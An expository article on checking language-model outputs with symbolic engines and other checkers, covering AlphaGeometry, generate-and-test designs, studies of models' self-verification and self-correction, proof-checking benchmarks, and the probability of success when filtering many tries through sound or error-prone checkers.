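# Checking language-model outputs with symbolic engines: AlphaGeometry and the limits of the method

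## What it means to check a model's output with a symbolic engine

A symbolic engine is a deterministic program that applies fixed rules to formal statements. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a statistical program that produces text. Since about 2020, researchers have been combining the two. The model proposes an answer, a proof or a single idea for a proof, and the engine checks whether the proposal holds. The best-known example is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024. It proves plane geometry theorems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students.

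Pairing a language model with a symbolic engine makes sense because the model will produce an answer to almost any problem, but with no guarantee that it is right. The engine can give that guarantee, but only for problems in its own formal language, and it can derive only what its rules allow.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a very large body of text. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this approximate retrieval, because the model reconstructs a likely completion word by word instead of returning exactly what was stored, as a database would. Language models now prove new theorems, which makes it hard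 to maintain Kambhampati's conclusion that they do not reason at all. But the point that their output carries no guarantee of correctness still holds. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but they produce the reasoning in the same way as the answer, and no step ensures that a sentence is true.

Prediction and truth are different targets. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that the first stage of training optimizes a model for predicting text, although people then use the same model to generate it. One might expect the problem to disappear if the training text contained no falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that it does not. Their argument splits all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and then considers an easier task,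 which is to look at a string and say whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test strings are half valid text and half random errors. The model's own error rate then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_iiv is the classifier's rate of mistakes ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after the first stage of training. In words, a model that would often misjudge validity must also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate. Birthdays show the effect well because they follow no pattern that a model could learn, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model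 will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise equal model that abstains when unsure.

A very small program could catch some of these errors. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which one line of code can find. The wrong answers were as fluent as a right one would have been. A false step in a proof can likewise read exactly like a valid one, so a reader may not be able to tell them apart by the prose alone.

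### Generators, checkers and two kinds of mistake

The generator is the language model that proposes an answer, a proof or an ingredient of a proof. The checker, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that accepts or rejects each proposal. A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance, or false positive, is a wrong answer that the checker passes. A false rejection, or false negative, is a right answer that the checker rejects or cannot settle in time.

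A programmer can easily write a checker that accidentally accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. If the checker tests only whether the player's expression equals 24, and not whether it uses the four given numbers, it will accept "12 + 12" in every round, which is a false acceptance. If the checker instead compares the expression with a stored list of solutions, and the list for 1, 1, 4 and 6 contains only "4 × 6 × 1 × 1", it will reject "4 × 6 + 1 − 1", which is a false rejection.

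A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it eventually accepts every right one. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Even a complete checker may need longer to accept a right answer than its user will wait, in which case a time limit makes it wrongly reject that answer.

Soundness and completeness also apply to the generator and checker as a combined system. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, observe that the system's soundness comes from the checker, while its completeness depends on whether the generator can produce all the candidates that might be needed. A poor generator attached to a sound checker will leave many problems unsolved, but it will not cause the system to return a wrong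 answer. Improving the checker cannot supply a right answer that the generator never proposes.

### Finding and checking

This arrangement is useful only if checking an answer takes less work than finding one. For many problems it takes far less, and graph coloring is a small example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. The task is to give each vertex one of a fixed number of colors so that no edge has the same color at both ends. Coloring a map so that neighboring countries differ is the same problem, with a vertex for each country and an edge for each shared border.

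*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses graph coloring, with a checker that loops over the edges and rejects the coloring if the two ends of any edge have the same color. (A full checker also confirms that every vertex has a color and that the coloring uses no more colors than the problem allows.) A graph of 20 vertices that can be drawn without crossing lines has at most 54 edges, so the checker makes at most 54 comparisons. But there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to color those vertices with three colors. A good search program will discard most of them in large batches, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph.

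Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. No one yet knows whether the two classes are the same, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Three-coloring a map belongs to a group of tens of thousands of problems, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

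For these problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one with known methods, but nobody has proved that this holds for every method, and better ones may appear. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that one of these problems, 3-SAT, takes time exponential in the number of its variables. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* (2026) describes the new algorithm, whose proof OpenAI also released in the proof-checking language Lean. But a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) points out, so the result neither settles P versus NP nor makes large problems easy.

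Checking is also quick only for some claims. A valid coloring is enough to show that a graph has one, but no equally short kind of evidence is known that works for every graph that has none. Eurasia Review recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the map data could confirm that the route visited each place once and add up its length, but proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on a single machine. A checker that only tests whether a route is valid can't show that it is the shortest.

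Formal proofs are relatively easy to check. Each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, so a program can check the proof line by line, regardless of how it was found. The proof may be enormous, but the work of checking it grows with its length, not with the number of proofs one might have tried.

### Three designs

Builders of these systems have divided the work between generator and checker in different ways, and three designs cover most of them.

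In an accept-or-reject setup, the model writes a complete answer and the checker only has to return yes or no. If it returns no, the system discards the answer and asks the model again, perhaps with the same prompt. A repeated prompt can produce a different answer because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. The system does not use failed answers to improve later ones.

**Reject with an explanation.** The checker also reports what is wrong, and the system puts that report into the next prompt. For a graph coloring, the report might list every edge whose ends share a color. Kambhampati and colleagues describe feedback ranging from a bare "try again" to one named error to a full list of errors. Their version of the design, LLM-Modulo, has several checkers, called critics. In a travel-planning task, one critic might compare the itinerary's cost with the traveler's budget while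 another looks for missing information. A controller combines the critics' reports into a single new prompt, and the loop continues until every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts. The system can also include critics of style, some of which may be language models, but the guarantee comes only from the sound critics of correctness.

A model can supply one thing that the symbolic engine cannot produce for itself and leave the engine to derive the rest, instead of writing the whole answer. AlphaGeometry works this way. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first derives what it can from the premises and gets stuck. The model then proposes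 a new point D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are therefore equal. The point D is an auxiliary construction, meaning a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention but that makes a proof possible. Trinh and colleagues note that earlier systems for general mathematics, such as the language model GPT-f, worked similarly, with the model supplying a term and a specialized program carrying out the algebra.

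In the third design, the model proposes a construction, such as "Let D be the midpoint of BC". This is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. If the construction is always possible and adds no new assumption about the original figure, it cannot lead a sound engine to a false theorem. A useless construction only adds running time. In the other two designs, the model's output contains the whole answer, so the checker has to examine every part of it for errors.

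This design needs a much more capable symbolic engine. A loop over edges can check a graph coloring but can't complete one. This is a large part of why Kambhampati and colleagues prefer critics to solvers, which search for an answer themselves. A solver can only handle problems that its language can express, and its search may take too long, whereas critics for separate requirements can run side by side. They concede that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a loop around a language model when it covers the problem. The two designs also overlap. Their framework allows "constructive" critics that suggest a repair to the plan, and they consider AlphaGeometry related to their own generate-and-test loop.

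### What every design needs

All three designs need a formal language in which each expression has exactly one meaning. A person or a program must state the task in that language, and a checking program must be able to decide, from the statement and the candidate alone, whether the candidate meets the requirement.

For graph coloring, the statement is just a list of edges and a number of colors, and the candidate is a list of vertices with their colors. Planning takes more work. Stechly and colleagues use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a task consists of the available actions, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. A checker follows a proposed plan action by action, rejects it if a precondition fails, and checks whether the goal holds at the end. Someone must first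 describe the actions correctly, because the checker judges plans by those descriptions even if they don't match the real world.

A symbolic engine for olympiad geometry needs a vocabulary of points, lines, circles and relations such as "collinear", and rules for deriving one relation from others. AlphaGeometry also generates random premises and traces each conclusion back to the premises it depends on, mainly to make training data for its language model. There is no accepted formal definition of a good essay, so a symbolic engine cannot check whether an essay is good.

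### Early history

The method of proposing candidates and then testing them, known as generate and test, dates from the first years of artificial intelligence, long before language models. Dendral, which began at Stanford University in the mid-1960s, proposed structures for an unknown organic molecule and compared each one with measurements from a mass spectrometer. Its generator followed explicit chemical rules, whereas a present-day system would use a trained model.

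Machine proof is older still. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems of logic, in 1956, and Herbert Gelernter presented a prover for plane geometry in 1959. Gelernter's program worked backwards from the theorem, looking for intermediate statements that would imply it, and dropped any that were false in a diagram of the figure. This check took little computation, though it could not prove that a statement was true.

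Geometry provers then developed along two lines, according to Trinh and colleagues. One turns the figure into algebra. Wu Wen-tsün's 1978 method writes the premises and the conclusion as polynomial equations in the points' coordinates, and it can in principle decide any geometric statement that takes the form of an equality. Its calculations can become too large to finish, and they do not resemble a proof a person would write. The other, which includes Gelernter's program, searches for a proof step by step using geometric rules. In 2000 Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described a deductive database, a program that repeatedly applies such rules to the known facts until no new facts appear.

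A program of that kind can exhaust its rules without reaching the theorem, usually because the proof needs a point that is not in the figure. Auxiliary constructions had been the hard part of the subject since 1959, and for decades researchers wrote heuristics for them by hand. Chou and colleagues supplied 18, alongside 75 deduction rules. One heuristic is to extend the line AO beyond O by the same length to a new point C when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. Such a list can contain only the tricks that its writers managed to put into rules. AlphaGeometry keeps the deductive database, adds algebraic reasoning, and uses a language model to choose constructions.

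## Why language models miss their own errors

The simplest checker to build would be the language model itself. A user could ask it in a second prompt whether its first answer is right, without writing a separate program or putting the problem into a formal language. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which is partly why many researchers expected this to work. But that argument applies to programs that carry out the check, and a language model can give a verdict on a graph problem without examining every edge.

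### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, then a leading model, with 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph coloring and two planning tasks, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. A Blocksworld plan must move a set of blocks from one arrangement to another. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words such as "succumb" and "pain", so familiarity with stacking blocks doesn't help.

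In the self-critique setup, GPT-4 wrote an answer, and the researchers asked it in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct and, if not, what was wrong. Any criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then had a sound program check the answers instead, and varied how much it reported: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. Finally, they removed the feedback and gave GPT-4 the original prompt up to 15 or 25 times, stopping when the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

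| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Program, accept or reject only | Program, first error | Program, all errors | Up to 15 fresh tries | Up to 25 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

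Self-critique clearly hurt performance in graph coloring, where the score fell from 16% to 2%. The score also fell by two problems in the Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld. Those drops are too small to show harm, but GPT-4's criticism did not bring the gains that the program's did.

Checking can make a system worse because GPT-4 has to write a new answer each time it rejects one. If it rejects a right answer, the new one may be wrong. Stechly and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 misjudged answers, using 4,100 expressions for the Game of 24 and 500 candidates for each of the other tasks.

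| Task | False acceptances (share of wrong answers) | False rejections (share of right answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost everything, so its low rates of false acceptance there are weak evidence that it can recognize errors. It judged 72.4% of the colorings correctly, but rejecting all 500 would have scored 76.4%, because 382 were wrong.

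The written criticisms were also unreliable. For graph coloring, they cited edges that the graph did not contain, and for planning, they misstated whether an action's preconditions held. One Game of 24 test gave GPT-4 only expressions that equal 24. GPT-4 calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labeled only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes got the arithmetic right and still rejected the expression.

Blocksworld is the exception, where self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%, though a sound program in the same loop raised it to between 60% and 87%. Self-critique can also end with the model approving an invalid plan. In an earlier Blocksworld experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that GPT-4 had approved 92 of the loop's 100 final plans, and that 38 of those 92 were invalid. This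 is much worse than the 18.6% in the table suggests, at least partly because the loop stops at the first plan the model accepts and so tends to end on plans that GPT-4 wrongly accepted.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having a sound checker and enough attempts, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Three of the four tasks support this. In graph coloring, a bare rejection did as well as a list of every bad edge, and 15 fresh tries with no feedback did slightly better than either. Fresh tries also take less computation, since the prompt does not grow with each failed attempt. But in Blocksworld, the model reached 87% accuracy when told its first error, against 60% with a bare rejection and 72% with 25 fresh tries. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction, 86% against 74%, on 50 problems. Mystery Blocksworld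 showed no such benefit despite having the same structure, so an error report may help only a model that can already handle the task fairly well.

Without a checker, taking the most common of 15 answers scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks, about the same as a single answer. GPT-4 often produced a right answer among its attempts, but wrong answers outnumbered it. The sound checker could still pick out the right one.

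### The same error in two places

GPT-4 received each of its answers again in a new prompt. A model can also detect and correct a mistake before it finishes an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) examined how often models do this.

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Tsui placed the same error on either side of such a marker. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user's error but leaves the same error in its own reply must have the knowledge to correct it. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

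blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level word problems with an error planted in the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made.

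The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length. However, all the replies tested contained an error, so these figures do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

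Tsui inserted the errors, so the 64.5% also doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. In another test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to recognize the errors they caught. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

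### Proposed causes

Tsui attributes these missed errors mainly to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the data contains few texts in which the writer notices a mistake and corrects it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several public training sets. The median response contained none in five sets of ordinary instructions and answers, compared with 170 in OpenThoughts3, a set of responses from a reasoning model.

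Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,306 examples from a set of reasoning traces rich in such corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. The improvement appeared on mathematical problems even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern of rechecking its text rather than new mathematics. Models with full reasoning training had small blind spots. Some were slightly negative, meaning that the models recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from the user's.

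In a second experiment, Tsui recorded the activations of two small models (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) at the last token of the error, and averaged the difference between the two versions of the conversation. Subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply made it correct the error more often, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. The model's internal record of whose turn it is therefore influences whether it makes a correction. But "Wait" barely shifted the activations in the same direction, so it must work mostly through some other mechanism, which Tsui does not explain.

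Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical account. As a model generates text, a small disturbance to its internal state passes from each step to the next. A matrix can describe each passage, and the product of these matrices gives the effect over the whole text. Let ρ be the product's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When the product is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and some persist or grow if ρ is 1 or more. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, because the model's later predictions then come to agree with the error. They add that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction only if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

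The two parts of Petrova and Vejsiu's theory are inconsistent with each other. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it, and they call the threshold vacuous in that range. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, where their own theorem implies that there is no blind spot to remove. They also treat the model's error as a disturbance of its internal state and the user's error as fixed text, but in Tsui's main experiment both errors were inserted as fixed text. The training-data explanation has much better support, because when Tsui changed the data, the model's behavior changed too.

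### Provers that check their own work

If training causes much of the problem, different training should reduce it, and results on olympiad mathematics suggest it does. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without a proof assistant or other symbolic checker. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then reported solving five of the six with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, by having it repeatedly review and revise its own proofs.

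These results disprove the strong claim that a language model needs a symbolic engine to complete a long, difficult proof. They are weaker evidence about self-checking, because people made the final judgment on whether the proofs were right. A gold-medal score doesn't show how many flawed proofs the model would have approved on its own.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, to check its own proofs. The company first trained a model to grade proofs, then used the grades to train a second model to write proofs. The training rewarded the second model for finding and fixing problems in its work before submitting it. DeepSeek reported gold-level results on the 2025 IMO problems for this system too.

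Training also improves a model's judgment of proofs it did not write. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,904 proofs labeled "correct" or "incorrect". They estimated that experts would have needed at least 1,200 hours to label them all. For most of the proofs, they instead collected five verdicts from three language models, kept only the proofs on which all five agreed, and had people check samples from each source. They then trained models to write an analysis and give a verdict, rewarding them when the verdict matched the label. On 238 proofs labeled by people, their largest model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

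Yang and colleagues ran into a training problem that may help explain why models accept too many flawed proofs. A model can accept a proof in very few words, but it has to locate a flaw to reject one. A standard training method gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one, so rewarding the model when it accepted a proof and happened to be right taught it to accept with hardly any analysis. Yang and colleagues had to change the weighting to prevent this. Even then, their smallest model rejected only 56% to 62% of flawed proofs after training, depending on the kind of flaw, compared with 41% to 53% before.

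### How well models check proofs in 2026

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder test, VerifierBench, which contains 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics, each with a verdict and an analysis by experts. The table shows how five of the eleven models did when they only had to decide whether each proof was valid.

| Model | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
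|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

Several of these models accepted more than half of the flawed proofs. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary collection, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which repeated checks by another model had disagreed. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs more often than most of the models did. It rejected 95, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. It also sometimes rejected flawed proofs for the wrong reason. When a rejection counted only if the model's analysis agreed with the experts', GPT-5.5's success rate on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

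Models that wrote better proofs were not reliably better at checking proofs overall. On 31 doctoral-level problems, proof-writing skill had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ability to reject flawed proofs, but a correlation of only 0.21 with overall checking ability. A structural error, such as an incomplete argument, was the main fault in only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but as a checker the model accepted 25 proofs with errors of that kind.

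Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker from a much smaller model, using about 2,000 expert annotations. The checker read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it judged the proof valid every time. On 94 proofs held back from training, it accepted 15.0% of the flawed proofs and rejected 20.6% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 20.0% and rejected 36.8%.

Olympiad proofs appear easier to judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compared two leading models with four smaller open ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models more often gave different verdicts when asked about the same proof three times. The wording of the prompt affected every model's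 judgments. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in cases where a model had passed a flawed proof. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty step in its own analysis and declared it valid. In other cases it supplied a missing argument itself and then credited the proof with it. One of their prompts uses this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof first and reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. Prompts this strict also lead models to reject many correct proofs. A revised set, which passed a proof if the model accepted it in at least 8 of 12 readings, raised Qwen3.5-35B's score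 from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection.

Judging a proof is easier for a model that can compare it with a known solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave models a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human graders. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the graders on 85.5% of 200 proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of the cost. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%, because the graders had failed most of them. On the full set of 1,000, Grayzel tried accepting a proof only when three inexpensive models all passed it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

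Models graded proofs better with a reference solution in the most recent measurement, from October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked 14 models to grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The sample is small, and awarding partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is valid. Still, a new theorem has no reference solution, so the lower figure is closer to what a mathematician could expect when using a model to check a new proof.

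### Whether the limit is permanent

In these experiments, language models tended to miss their own errors, but that does not prove that they could never detect them. Neither does the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which ties a model's errors to how badly it misjudges validity but does not rule out improvement in that judgment. The tendency to miss errors has weakened with reasoning training, training on expert verdicts and repeated readings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already have successors, which may do better still.

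Even a much better model would offer a different kind of assurance from a sound symbolic checker. The model's accuracy is an average over the proofs in a test, and it can change with the wording of a prompt or the kind of mathematics. A sound checker's guarantee also covers proofs unlike any its builders had seen.

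## What filtering can and cannot achieve

With a sound checker, GPT-4 solved more problems by making more attempts. The possible gain depends on how often the generator is right and how often the checker is wrong. A short calculation shows that false acceptances do much more harm than false rejections.

### Many tries with a perfect checker

Suppose a generator answers a problem correctly with probability p, and each try is independent of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A sound and complete checker will recognize any right answer among them, so the chance of solving the problem is

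1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 problems when it gave one answer per problem. The table compares the formula's predictions for p = 5% with what Stechly and colleagues measured, including a longer run of 150 tries.

| Tries per problem | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54% | 28% |
| 25 | 72% | 42% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 70% |

Part of the gap could be chance, because the 5% comes from only five solved problems. If GPT-4's true success rate were 2.2% on every problem, the formula would predict 28% after 15 tries and 43% after 25, almost exactly as measured. But it would predict 96% after 150 tries, far more than the 70% GPT-4 reached. A single success rate can't fit all three results, so the problems must differ in difficulty.

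An average success rate is misleading when problems differ in difficulty. If a model solves 10 problems out of 100 half the time and never solves the other 90, its average is 5%, but no number of tries will take it past 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model solved 27% of them on an average try. If every problem were equally hard, it would be expected to solve 96% of them at least once in 10 tries. Calculating the chance separately for each problem and then averaging gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

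Further tries therefore bring smaller and smaller gains. On a single problem with p = 5%, every 14 or so additional tries halve the chance of failure. Across a whole collection, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once often rises much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). On 128 MATH problems, the failure rate for each problem fell exponentially, in line with the formula. But a few problems had tiny success rates, and after many tries these made up most of the problems still unsolved. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate eventually falls as k^(−b). Halving it then takes 2^(1/b) times as many tries (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026), which is four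 times as many for b = 0.5 and sixteen times as many for b = 0.25.

Extra tries help most on problems of intermediate difficulty. Spending the most tries on the hardest problems is therefore often a mistake, though Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found at least 13 papers that do this. If each try succeeds with probability p, the sixteenth try is the first to succeed with probability p(1 − p)^15. This is 2.4% if p is 1 in 16, but only 0.1% if p is 1 in 1,000, and almost nothing if p is one half, since an earlier try will nearly always have succeeded. Directing tries to the problems of intermediate difficulty requires knowing which ones they are. When Bae estimated this from a related model's past runs, the share solved on the hardest collection rose from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 tries per problem. Without such information, no method did better than giving each unsolved problem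 a turn.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. Among all answers, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When GPT-4 checked its own answers in the Game of 24, it accepted 79.3% of the right ones (t = 0.793) and 10.4% of the wrong ones (f = 0.104). If 5% of 1,000 answers are right (p = 0.05), a checker with these rates accepts about 40 of the 50 right answers and about 99 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 29% of the accepted answers are right, even though the checker rejects nearly 90% of the wrong ones, because there are so many more wrong answers. If f were 0, all the accepted answers would be right, however poor the generator.

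The 29% is probably too high. Stechly and colleagues measured the error rates on 4,100 expressions. About a quarter were right, and nearly all the wrong ones were either random or correct solutions with one number or operation changed. Only 100 expressions came from GPT-4's own attempts. The published totals imply that GPT-4 accepted about a third of the wrong answers among those 100. With f at one third, only about 11% of accepted answers would be right.

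Lowering f makes a large difference. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to check each expression step by step, it accepted only 6 of 3,071 wrong expressions and rejected 4.3% of the right ones. By the same formula, about 96% of accepted answers would then be right. The self-critique loop solved 32% of the problems, up from 3%, compared with 38% when a sound program did the checking and reported the error. Checking step by step took 17 times as many output tokens, and it did not help with graph coloring, where the loop solved none of the problems.

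### Why more tries cannot fix it

Additional tries produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as before, and the checker accepts them at the same rates. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that makes N tries and returns one of the accepted answers at random. If a = pt is the chance that a try is right and accepted, and s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that it is accepted at all, the system returns a right answer with probability

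(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. With GPT-4's rates, the system succeeds 4% of the time after one try and 26% after 15, and can never exceed 29%. After 15 tries, it also returns a wrong answer 64% of the time. In those cases, a sound checker would have returned a right answer if one of the tries had produced one, and nothing otherwise.

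False rejections do much less harm. If f = 0 and t = 0.793, every accepted answer is still right, and the system needs about 19 tries to reach the success rate that a complete checker would reach in 15. But the system must have time for the extra tries. In software-repair tasks that Iyengar examined, an AI agent's single attempts succeeded 32.5% of the time, but only 25.1% after a language-model checker filtered them, because the checker discarded some good repairs. More tries also won't help if the checker rejects every right answer to a problem, for example because of a time limit.

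Bae's experiments show the same asymmetry. Choosing which problems to retry still helped when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but gave almost no benefit when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

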